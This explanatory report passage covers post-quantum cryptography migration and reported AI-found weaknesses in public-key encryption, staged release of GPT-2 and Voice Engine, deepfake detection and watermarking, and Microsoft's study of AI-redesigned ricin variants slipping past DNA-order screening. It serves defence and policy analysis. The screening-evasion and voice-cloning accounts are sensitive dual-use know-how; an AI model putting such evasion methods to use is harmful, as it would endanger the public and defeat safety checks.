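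An ordinary computer can do this for 35, but real RSA numbers usually have more than 600 digits, and their patterns are far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. It can calculate the remainders for a vast range of powers together, and Shor found a way to make the results that don't fit the pattern's length cancel out. Reading the qubits then gives a number that makes the length easy to calculate. A variation of the method breaks Diffie and Hellman's key agreement and elliptic-curve encryption, a later system with much shorter keys.

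Ciphers in which both sides share one key are much safer than public-key methods, because a quantum computer speeds up the search for a shared key far less, and a longer key makes up for it. But browsers and websites use public-key methods to agree on the shared key. A spy can record a whole conversation today and, once a quantum computer exists, work out the shared key from the opening exchange and read the rest. The NSA believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose, according to its announcement of 2 December 2026, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* (Design & Reuse).

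Nobody knows when a quantum computer able to break RSA encryption will exist, and both better mathematics and better hardware can bring the date forward. In 2019 the researchers Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common size of RSA key would take 20 million error-prone qubits. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than a million.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test of whether there is still time. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration to new encryption will take, and z the number of years until the attack exists. Some of the data is already exposed, or will be before the migration ends, if

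$$x + y > z.$$

This resembles the condition for a useful lead, with y covering the time to build and adopt a defence. It has an extra term, x, because the attack works on old recordings. A patch protects a computer from the day someone installs it, but new encryption does not protect messages that a spy has already copied.

Suppose a hospital begins to migrate in 2026 and finishes in 2035, so y is 9. It must keep patient records secret for 25 years, and a quantum computer that can read them arrives in 2040, so z is 14. The 25 years of secrecy and 9 years of migration add up to 34, far more than 14. A record sent in 2034 should stay secret until 2059, but a spy who copied it could read it in 2040, 19 years early. A faster migration would protect only future records. Even if the hospital replaced all its encryption overnight, anything it had sent since 2015 would still be within its 25 years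 of secrecy when the quantum computer arrived.

A shop that sends card numbers, which expire after four years, is in a better position. Its sum is 13, so the last card numbers it sends under the old encryption expire a year before the attack arrives. If the attack arrives in 2032 instead, z falls to 6 and the shop also finishes its move too late. Card numbers sent from 2028 onwards would still be valid when an attacker could read them, and from 2032 until the shop finishes in 2035, an attacker could read new ones almost as soon as they were sent.

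The danger is less uniform than the inequality's yes or no answer implies. Data is exposed only if somebody recorded it, and spies are more likely to store diplomatic cables than shopping orders. The first quantum computers able to break encryption would probably also need hours or days for each key, so their owners would have to choose targets.

### From the warning to the standards

Official planning began long after Shor's paper. In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms, and advised suppliers that had not yet adopted its elliptic-curve standards to save their money for that move. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers around the world to submit designs for such algorithms.

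NIST accepted 69 submissions in the first round and let anyone try to break them. This took years but caught serious mistakes. In 2022 Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break Rainbow, one of the finalists for digital signatures, in a weekend. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither attack needed a quantum computer. Outsiders could check every argument before anyone depended on the result, whereas IBM had kept its reasons for the design of DES secret.

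In August 2024 NIST published the first three standards, which CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026) lists as ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a shared key. Its security rests on the difficulty of finding the unknowns in a set of equations when each equation contains a small random error. School algebra can solve the equations without the errors, but with hundreds of unknowns the errors make that method fail, and nobody has found a fast one that works. Mathematicians describe such problems in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

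ML-DSA uses similar mathematics for digital signatures. SLH-DSA also makes signatures but depends on different mathematics. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memorandum, describes SLH-DSA as a fallback with larger signatures and slower signing.

Deadlines for using the standards have moved closer. In 2022 the US government aimed to remove most of the risk from its systems by 2035. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), issued in June 2026 as Executive Order 14412, requires the most important federal systems outside national security to use quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signing data by the end of 2031.

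NIST published its final timetable on 27 October 2026. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the timetable discourages RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will disallow them after 2035.

| Deadline | What has to change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems | CipherWatch |
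| 31 December 2030 | Key agreement in the most important federal systems | White House |
| 31 December 2031 | Digital signatures in the same systems | White House |
| 2035 | All remaining federal systems outside national security | Vought |

The order sets no legal deadline for most private organisations. It proposes a 2030 rule for government contractors, but only tells agencies to help owners of critical infrastructure make plans. A private hospital or water company that does not sell to the government can take longer.

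### How far adoption had got

By late 2026, the move to post-quantum encryption was much further along in key agreement on the web than anywhere else. Google turned on post-quantum key agreement for desktop users of Chrome in 2024, and Apple included it in its 2025 operating systems. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported that more than half of the traffic it received from people, rather than automated programs, used it. The share had been a few per cent at the start of 2024, and has probably risen since October 2025 as people replace old phones and browsers. But this figure covers only the link between the visitor and Cloudflare, and the onward link to the website's own server may still use the old encryption.

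This part moved quickly because a few companies control the software at both ends of a connection, and because each can upgrade without waiting for everyone else. Most users never notice the change. As Vought explains, a browser can open a connection by offering both an old and a new kind of key. If the server supports both, the two computers combine the results, and an attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic. If it doesn't, they can use the old method alone.

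Websites also need certificates, signed files that show that a public key belongs to the bank or shop named in them. The move to quantum-resistant certificates has hardly begun. One problem is size, since the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes and a common elliptic-curve signature takes 64. Opening a secure connection typically involves five signatures and two public keys, so a straight swap would add about 14 kilobytes each time. The companies that issue certificates, the makers of the hardware that stores their keys and the browser developers also have to agree on a new format.

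New certificates also protect nobody until browsers stop accepting the old ones. A criminal who could forge an RSA signature could use a fake RSA certificate to impersonate a bank that had already switched. Browser makers cannot refuse old certificates until nearly every website has a new one. Replacing certificates seemed less urgent, because forging a signature in 2040 would not let anyone impersonate a bank in 2026.

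Embedded devices such as electricity meters and car controllers take even longer to switch. A device checks the signature on each software update before installing it, often with a key or method built into the chip at the factory. Anyone who could forge that signature could install any program on the device. The NSA warns in its announcement that the signature check may be hard to update during a device's life and that owners may have to replace the hardware. A controller installed in 2026 with the old kind of signature may still be running in 2045.

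Government agencies have many old systems and a slow budget process. Under Vought's schedule, they spend 2026 and 2027 mainly on finding where they use encryption and making plans, then run trials before the main migration of important systems from 2028 to 2030. Their first plans were due on 22 October 2026. Vought notes that agencies have already identified some old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate. Under the memorandum, they are to give priority to replacing or shutting down any that cannot support the new encryption. CipherWatch, a minor trade site, claimed in April that most organisations had not even made an inventory of their encryption, but it gave no figures.

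A large part of web browsing already had protection against future decryption, but protection against forged signatures was still rare worldwide, so no single percentage can describe how far the move had progressed.

### The findings of December 2026

Almost all of these plans assumed that a quantum computer would be the first machine to break public-key encryption. In *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing*, Alspach (2026) reports that security experts think AI might find weaknesses in this encryption well before a quantum computer could break it.

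Two separate discoveries became public within a week. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the replacements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers agreed the attack was not practical. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

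The other discovery concerned encryption already in use, and its details are secret. On 2 December the NSA revealed that leading AI companies had told the government about it. The agency urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. The same day, eight companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

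Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

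The companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) thinks that the weaknesses probably affect the older systems that post-quantum encryption is meant to replace. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026). These accounts suggest a serious theoretical advance, but one far from an attack that anyone could use on the whole internet.

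The two companies now have a lead in the ordinary sense, but its length is unknown and may be short. Two teams found weaknesses separately within a few months, and a third developer with a comparable model might do the same. The announcement may also help rival laboratories, because they now know that the work can succeed, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima. They do not know which algorithm to attack, but the official advice to replace public-key methods narrows the choice.

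### What the earlier plans were worth

The warning about quantum computers led cryptographers to build a defence against a danger that the planners had mostly not foreseen. If cryptographers had waited for a shock, they would have started designing replacements in December 2026. The public competition took about eight years, and some plausible designs failed. Because NIST had already finished the standards, the NSA could tell people to install them. More than half of the human traffic through Cloudflare also had a second layer that should still protect it if the old layer fails.

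Some of this was luck, because the new standards happen to use mathematics that the secret findings do not affect. Anthropic's lattice papers show that AI may weaken the replacements too. NIST has a partial answer in two algorithms that do not use lattices: SLH-DSA and HQC, the latter a planned alternative to ML-KEM. The NSA also wants organisations to buy systems that let them change the algorithm without replacing the equipment.

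The schedules for adoption held up less well. In 2023 Rob Joyce, by then the head of cybersecurity at the NSA, called the transition "a long-term intensive community effort". In October 2026 NIST still allowed the old algorithms until 2035. Five weeks later, the NSA wanted the transition to speed up immediately. In Mosca's terms, planners had chosen y to fit their guess about quantum computers, but that guess covered only one of the ways z could shrink.

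Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest evidence that some of the delay was a choice. They had planned to take several years, and after the discovery they gave themselves about seven months. If they meet the new date, the old one was based more on how urgent the work seemed than on how long it had to take. Few other organisations could move as fast. Both companies are young, with skilled engineers and relatively modern software, whereas a hospital has to wait for manufacturers to update its scanners, as NHS trusts found in 2017. The companies' new date may also be partly for show, since they had just asked everyone else to hurry.

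Still, these two companies know more about the weaknesses than anyone except the government, and they intend to finish three and a half years before the 2030 federal deadline. Other organisations have to judge what that schedule implies without seeing the evidence. Otto reports that Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged those with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised a "measured approach" for most users.

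### Criticism of the secrecy

The first complaint was that officials had confused people. On 2 December the NSA described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, but Caputo and colleagues write that even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how a lack of information led to rumours that banks and much of the internet would be open to attack within weeks. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply.

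The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warns that two AI companies and the officials they consult are becoming the private owners of knowledge about where the internet's encryption fails. In Prince's case, for example, Cloudflare got a briefing, so it could decide what to fix first. A small company that runs a payment system had to treat every use of RSA and elliptic curves as equally urgent, although the weakness may affect only some of them.

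The companies have a good reason to withhold the method. A software maker can repair most flaws in days or weeks, and coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a set period, gives it time to do so. A patch can't repair a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics. Everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, which will take years, so publishing the method on the usual timetable would give it to attackers long before most people had switched. The companies have less reason to hide the algorithm's name, which would help attackers choose where to look but would also help thousands of organisations decide what to replace first.

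Secrecy also makes the warning harder to believe. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argue that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but outsiders cannot check a result they have not seen, and a company that sells AI benefits from announcing that its models are powerful. Confirmation from governments helps. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, judged the discovery new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). People who remember the NSA's part in choosing the length of the DES key may want a second opinion from experts who do not work for a code-breaking agency.

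Government control of future research may matter more than the silence about these findings. In *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*, Abdullahi (2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering restrictions on AI-assisted cryptography research. In *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, Vegter (2026) calls the scare overblown and sees the NSA's push for control as the bigger worry. Anthropic and OpenAI unsurprisingly oppose such limits, since they do the research. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

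Goldwasser's argument against a ban on looking for weaknesses is strong. An American ban would not bind a Chinese laboratory, and it would deprive defenders of the early warning that led the two companies to bring forward their migration. The argument is less persuasive as a case for publishing every attack, because publication would mainly help criminals who could not find the weaknesses themselves.

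## Deepfakes, withheld generators and detection tools

OpenAI withheld technology it thought dangerous long before its models found weaknesses in encryption. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user types, and warned that people might use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It published a small version with 8% as many parameters as the full model, which had 1.5 billion, and withheld the full model, the training data and the code. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, according to Synced (2019).

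*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose of holding back GPT-2 as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. GPT-2 is an unusually direct test of the assumption that a technological lead buys time for defence, because the leader withheld its model specifically so that people could prepare.

### What nine months produced

OpenAI used the gaps between releases to weigh the risks as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It also shared the unreleased model with outside researchers, much as Anthropic later did with Claude Mythos Preview. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute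 showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their ideology. Two other universities studied its biases and how easily software could detect its writing.

OpenAI also built a detector, by training an existing language model to tell passages written by GPT-2 from passages on ordinary web pages. It recognised about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI thought this was too low for the detector to work alone. It had estimated in August that a practical system would need 99.9% to 99.99%.

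The reason is that most text is genuine. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the fakes but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flagged posts are genuine. At 99.9% accuracy it would catch 9,990 fakes and wrongly flag 990 posts, which human moderators could check.

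OpenAI lost its lead before its release schedule ended. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days after OpenAI pointed out that none had published a full-size copy, two master's students at Brown University published one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience with language models. They adapted public code from a similar model, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing that Google provided. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests.

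Copying was not always so easy. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes another copy, which took about a week to train, but the *Addendum* reports that its creator later found it performed significantly worse than the original. Still, OpenAI's lead over the public was about six months, and a close substitute for the full model was publicly available for the last eleven weeks of the staged release. OpenAI continued the staged release anyway, to give other developers a complete example to learn from.

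OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November. That is weak evidence about its preparations, because GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs and was not much use to a propagandist. The better models that the researchers worried about reached the public over the next few years, and by then detection had, if anything, fallen further behind. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a new detector that recognised only 26% of machine-written text in its own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. It withdrew the detector that July.

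A leak can also end a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a website before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### Voice Engine and the banks

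In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, a program that uses a 15-second recording of a person's voice to read a text in that voice. It starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until the sound matches how that person would probably say the words. OpenAI showed the program to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). It also used the program to give ChatGPT a choice of voices based on paid actors.

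The public learned of the cloning ability on 29 March 2024. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI said it would not release the tool widely for the time being, and urged banks to stop using voices to confirm who was calling. Many banks let customers log in to telephone banking by voice. The bank turns a recording of the customer into a voiceprint, a set of measurements of how they speak, and compares each new call with it.

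OpenAI had almost no lead in voice cloning when it previewed Voice Engine. Fortune (2024) noted that several start-ups already sold the technology. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox had used a free service from ElevenLabs, a start-up, to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. He needed five minutes of recorded speech. The next month a reporter in Australia got past the government's voice check with four minutes, as Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* describes.

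Withholding Voice Engine may have denied criminals an especially convenient tool, but they could still clone voices by other means. The advice to banks wasn't new either. A month before the preview, the ABA Banking Journal (2024), the magazine of American banks' trade association, reported that voice checks had a reputation as one of the most vulnerable kinds of biometric check.

Banks responded slowly. In late 2024 the BBC reporter Shari Vahl played a clone of her own voice to Santander and Halifax, and both systems accepted it. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl points out that she was calling from her registered number, so a thief would also have needed her unlocked phone. But the voice check was supposed to keep out a thief who had already stolen the phone. Santander said it had seen no fraud from voice ID, and both banks thought it safer than asking customers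 for passwords and personal details. They may have been right, since criminals can buy stolen passwords in bulk.

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints and that accepting them was "a crazy thing to still be doing", according to Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). Two months earlier, Amazon had stopped selling its voice recognition service for call centres to new customers. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* gives May 2026 as the end date for existing customers. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks that instead kept the voice check and combined it with a PIN or a security question.

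In March 2026, the American financial industry and its regulators published joint guidance on AI attacks against identity checks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). That was three years after Cox's experiment. Lloyds Bank, whose system he fooled, still has a web page inviting customers to set up Voice ID.

OpenAI withheld voice cloning for longer than the rest of the market. BGR found that its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, was still limited to a few partners more than a year after its preview. OpenAI now lets approved business customers clone a voice, but the speaker must first record a sentence giving consent, and that recording has to match the voice sample. xAI lets customers clone a voice from up to two minutes of audio.

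### Why detectors fail on new generators

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has created or altered to show someone doing or saying something they never did. The word dates from 2017, when a Reddit user with that name posted pornography with actresses' faces pasted onto other women's bodies. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had already begun a detection research programme called Media Forensics in 2016. Its tools looked for disturbed pixels, impossible shadows and details that contradicted the claimed time or place. The programme's successor, Semantic Forensics, looked for mistakes of meaning, such as mismatched earrings.

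Most modern detectors learn from examples, as OpenAI's did. Researchers train a model on thousands of real and fake videos until it can separate them, without specifying which differences matter. The model learns to detect traces that generators leave. A face-swapping program may leave a faint seam along the jaw, and an image generator may leave a regular pattern when it enlarges a small picture. A new generator leaves different traces, so the detector may miss its fakes. Social networks also compress videos, which can erase the seam.

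Facebook and its partners measured this weakness in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020. They hired more than 3,000 actors and made over 100,000 clips for the more than 2,000 contestants to train on. The best detector on the public test was right about 83% of the time. The overall winner, which had ranked fourth on that test, was right about 65% of the time on 10,000 clips that the contestants had never seen, some of which came from the internet. Half of these clips were fake, so random guessing would have scored about 50%.

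Five years later, detectors still did much worse on real-world deepfakes than in tests. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set published in March 2025, consists of fake and genuine material that circulated on social media in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on it than on older tests for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Commercial detectors did better, especially after training on similar material, but did not match human forensic analysts. Also in 2025, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and a South Korean university tested 16 leading detectors and found none that could reliably identify real-world deepfakes.

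The best laboratory scores of 2025 were much higher. UNITE, a detector from the University of California, Riverside, and Google, examines the whole frame instead of only the face, so it can also judge videos with no people in them. It scored between 95% and 99% on four collections of face-swapped videos. But these were research collections, and Deepfake-Eval-2024 had just shown that such scores can fall sharply on material from the internet. Even at 95%, a detector would have the same problem with false accusations as the GPT-2 detector.

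Banks combine deepfake detection with other checks. In July 2026, Paul Benda told a Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association that no single "deepfake detector" could solve the problem (Benda 2026, *Testimony of Paul Benda*). Banks also check the device, the customer's usual behaviour and the payment itself, and may confirm a request through a separate channel. If a fraudster gets past a voice detector one time in five and a check on unusual payments one time in ten, and the two fail independently, only one attempt in 50 gets past both. The combination protects less when the checks tend to fail together. For example, someone who steals a customer's phone has the customer's number and may also find recordings that help them imitate the customer's voice.

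### Marking content at its source

A generator's maker can avoid some of this guesswork by marking its output. C2PA, a technical standard from a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, attaches a signed record to a file. The record can name the camera or AI model that made the file and list later edits. It also contains a fingerprint of the content, so altering the picture without updating the record breaks the match. The signature, like the one on a website's certificate, shows which company vouches for the record.

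The record is easy to lose. A screenshot does not preserve it, and many platforms delete it when they process an upload. Most genuine photographs have no record, so a missing one does not prove that an image is fake.

SynthID, which Google DeepMind launched in 2023, puts the mark in the content itself. In pictures, it changes the pixels in ways that people can't see but Google's software can detect, often even after someone has cropped or compressed the file. In text, it influences the choice of words. A language model usually has several suitable candidates for the next word. In a simplified version of the method, a secret key labels about half of them "high", and the model picks those more often.

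A 400-word passage written by a person would contain about 200 high words, usually within 20 either way. If the generator raises the share to 60%, the passage will contain about 240, a count that human writing would reach by chance less than once in 10,000 passages. In a 20-word message, however, the expected count rises only from 10 to 12, which could easily happen by chance. Paraphrasing the text removes the mark.

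Marks can produce very few false accusations, which is a large advantage over detectors. They also don't become useless when a generator improves, since its maker can build the mark into the new version. But they work only if the maker cooperates. Anyone who runs an open-weight image model can delete the code that adds the mark, and criminals have good reason to do so.

Platforms fail to pass on to viewers much of the marking that AI-generated content already carries. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, which adds a C2PA record, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. The same month *Indicator*, a publication about online deception, reported on 516 test posts of AI-generated material on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube.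 The platforms had correctly labelled about 30% of them. Several of these companies had publicly promised to label AI content and mostly knew how to do it, but they had no reason to hurry.

Governments have begun to supply one.

| Place | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| China | Visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | Notice that content is AI-generated | 22 January 2026 |
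| India | Labels on synthetic content and faster removal | 20 February 2026 |
| United States | Removal of intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | 19 May 2026 for platforms |
| European Union | Machine-readable marks and disclosure of deepfakes | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |

America's Take It Down Act covers both real and AI-made intimate images shared without consent. Publishing them became a federal crime when President Trump signed the act in May 2025, but platforms had another year to set up a removal process. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) explains that India's rules also aim to make synthetic material traceable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to start marking their output.

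### The fakes people feared and the ones that came

Much of the early preparation was for political deception. OpenAI's partners studied fake news and extremist propaganda, and OpenAI cited the 2024 elections as a reason for caution with Voice Engine. Some political fakes did appear. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission responded within three weeks by ruling that an existing law against robocalls covered AI voices.

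The expected flood of deceptive election deepfakes did not come in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also doubt that cyber defenders need a long lead, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. About half were not meant to deceive anyone, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers reviewed. Neither count includes fakes that nobody noticed, and both predate the realistic video generators of late 2025. A simple explanation that fits both counts is that people who want to believe something false rarely need good evidence for it, and often a misleading caption on an old photograph is enough.

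The forecasts look more accurate for fraud, where the victim does have to be convinced. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the head of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with a foreign deal. A caller posing as a partner in a large law firm then confirmed the request, according to Pro TV's *O bancă italiană, ținta unei fraude de 95 de milioane de euro* (2026). Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that the fraudsters used AI to clone a voice. Molesini told his finance department to arrange the transfers (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say*, 2026). The bank sent €95 million abroad and recovered more than half, but about €36 million is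 still missing.

Broader figures are less precise. Synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), though the starting number is not given and may have been small. Benda cites a survey of 14 large American banks in which scams by people impersonating the bank rose by 150% between 2024 and 2025. The survey did not separate scams that used AI from those that used only an ordinary phone call and a false caller ID, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

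Sexual imagery was the main use of deepfakes from the beginning. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Around the new year, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

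Detectors and labels do little for these victims. A woman whose colleagues pass around a fake nude of her suffers even if everyone knows it is fake, and a mark identifying the generator won't get it taken down. She needs the platform to remove it, but American platforms had no duty to do so until more than eight years after the first deepfakes appeared. Imposing that duty required no technical breakthrough, and the harm had been obvious since 2017, but lawmakers and companies had spent much of that time worrying about elections.

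There was also a simple defence against the fraud at Fideuram. Seth advises anyone who hears a familiar voice asking for money to hang up and call back on a number they already have. A bank could have required this for every large transfer before OpenAI built Voice Engine, and the rule would have worked just as well against a human impressionist.

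## Screening DNA orders against AI-designed toxins

Biologists can order a specific DNA sequence online from companies that make it and ship it within days. Many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. When the software finds a close match, staff look into what the DNA is for. Like deepfake detectors, the software can miss new threats that don't resemble old ones. In autumn 2023, two researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign a toxin so that the software failed to recognise it.

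A dangerous design can't hurt anyone until someone makes the molecule, so suppliers are well placed to stop it. They began screening orders voluntarily after some alarming events. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. In 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Suppliers later set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common checks, and by 2025 it had more than 40 members in ten countries.

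### The repair

A protein is a chain made from 20 kinds of amino acid. Their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Different chains can fold into much the same shape, so software that screens DNA orders for sequences similar to those of known toxins may miss a toxin with an unfamiliar sequence.

Suppliers had already dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Different DNA sequences can produce the same protein, so when biologists began changing the sequences routinely, every supplier had to compare proteins as well as DNA when screening orders. AI design tools pose a harder problem because they can change the protein itself.

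Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available tools to generate thousands of variants of ricin, a plant poison. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the screening software at two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, let the variants pass. Horvitz says the first internal report is dated 27 October 2023. The researchers showed it to a few trusted people in industry and government but kept it from the public while they worked on a fix, as people who find software flaws often do.

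The team then grew to include DNA suppliers and makers of screening software, and tested four screening tools on variants of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. It used software to predict the shapes of about 70,000 variants and focused on those that seemed most likely to work like the original. Wittmann says in a Microsoft Research podcast that the tools' performance on these differed widely and that in some cases they flagged barely any. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the average detection rate was 97% after the developers had updated their tools.

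The work took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. Around July 2024, the team told the consortium's members about the problem and where to get the updates. The team published a preprint that December, and *Science* published the full study on 2 October 2025. The most sensitive material, including the redesigned sequences and the code, is still not public. Researchers who want it have to apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and explain why they need it.

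Microsoft was the first, as far as anyone knows, to try the design tools against screening software. This was not a technological lead in the usual sense, because anyone could download the same tools. A hostile group could have run the same test at any point in those ten months, so the team could not know how long it had. The team gave its repair to competing suppliers before publishing, whereas IBM and the NSA had kept differential cryptanalysis from other cipher designers.

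The repair was also easy to spread. Suppliers do much of their screening with a few software tools, they already had an organisation through which to share the repair, and the biologists who order DNA did not have to install anything.

### What still gets through

On average, the updated tools missed 3% of the variants that seemed likeliest to work. The team made none of the variants in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many of the missed ones would be toxic (The Tech, 2025). A separate experiment with harmless proteins suggests that the danger was smaller than the first results implied, because the design tools might not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated software.

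*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) gave the four tools a harder test, using short fragments of the redesigned genes. Two of the tools recognised the fragments reliably without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues warn that this kind of screening will stop working if AI learns to design functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of checking what it looks like, would be better, but none is ready for use.

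The people who run screening are less confident than the 97% figure suggests. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who took part in the study, wants it repeated every six months because the design tools it used were already two years old when *Science* published it. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate unless updated. All three work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, and Alexanian also co-wrote the Microsoft study.

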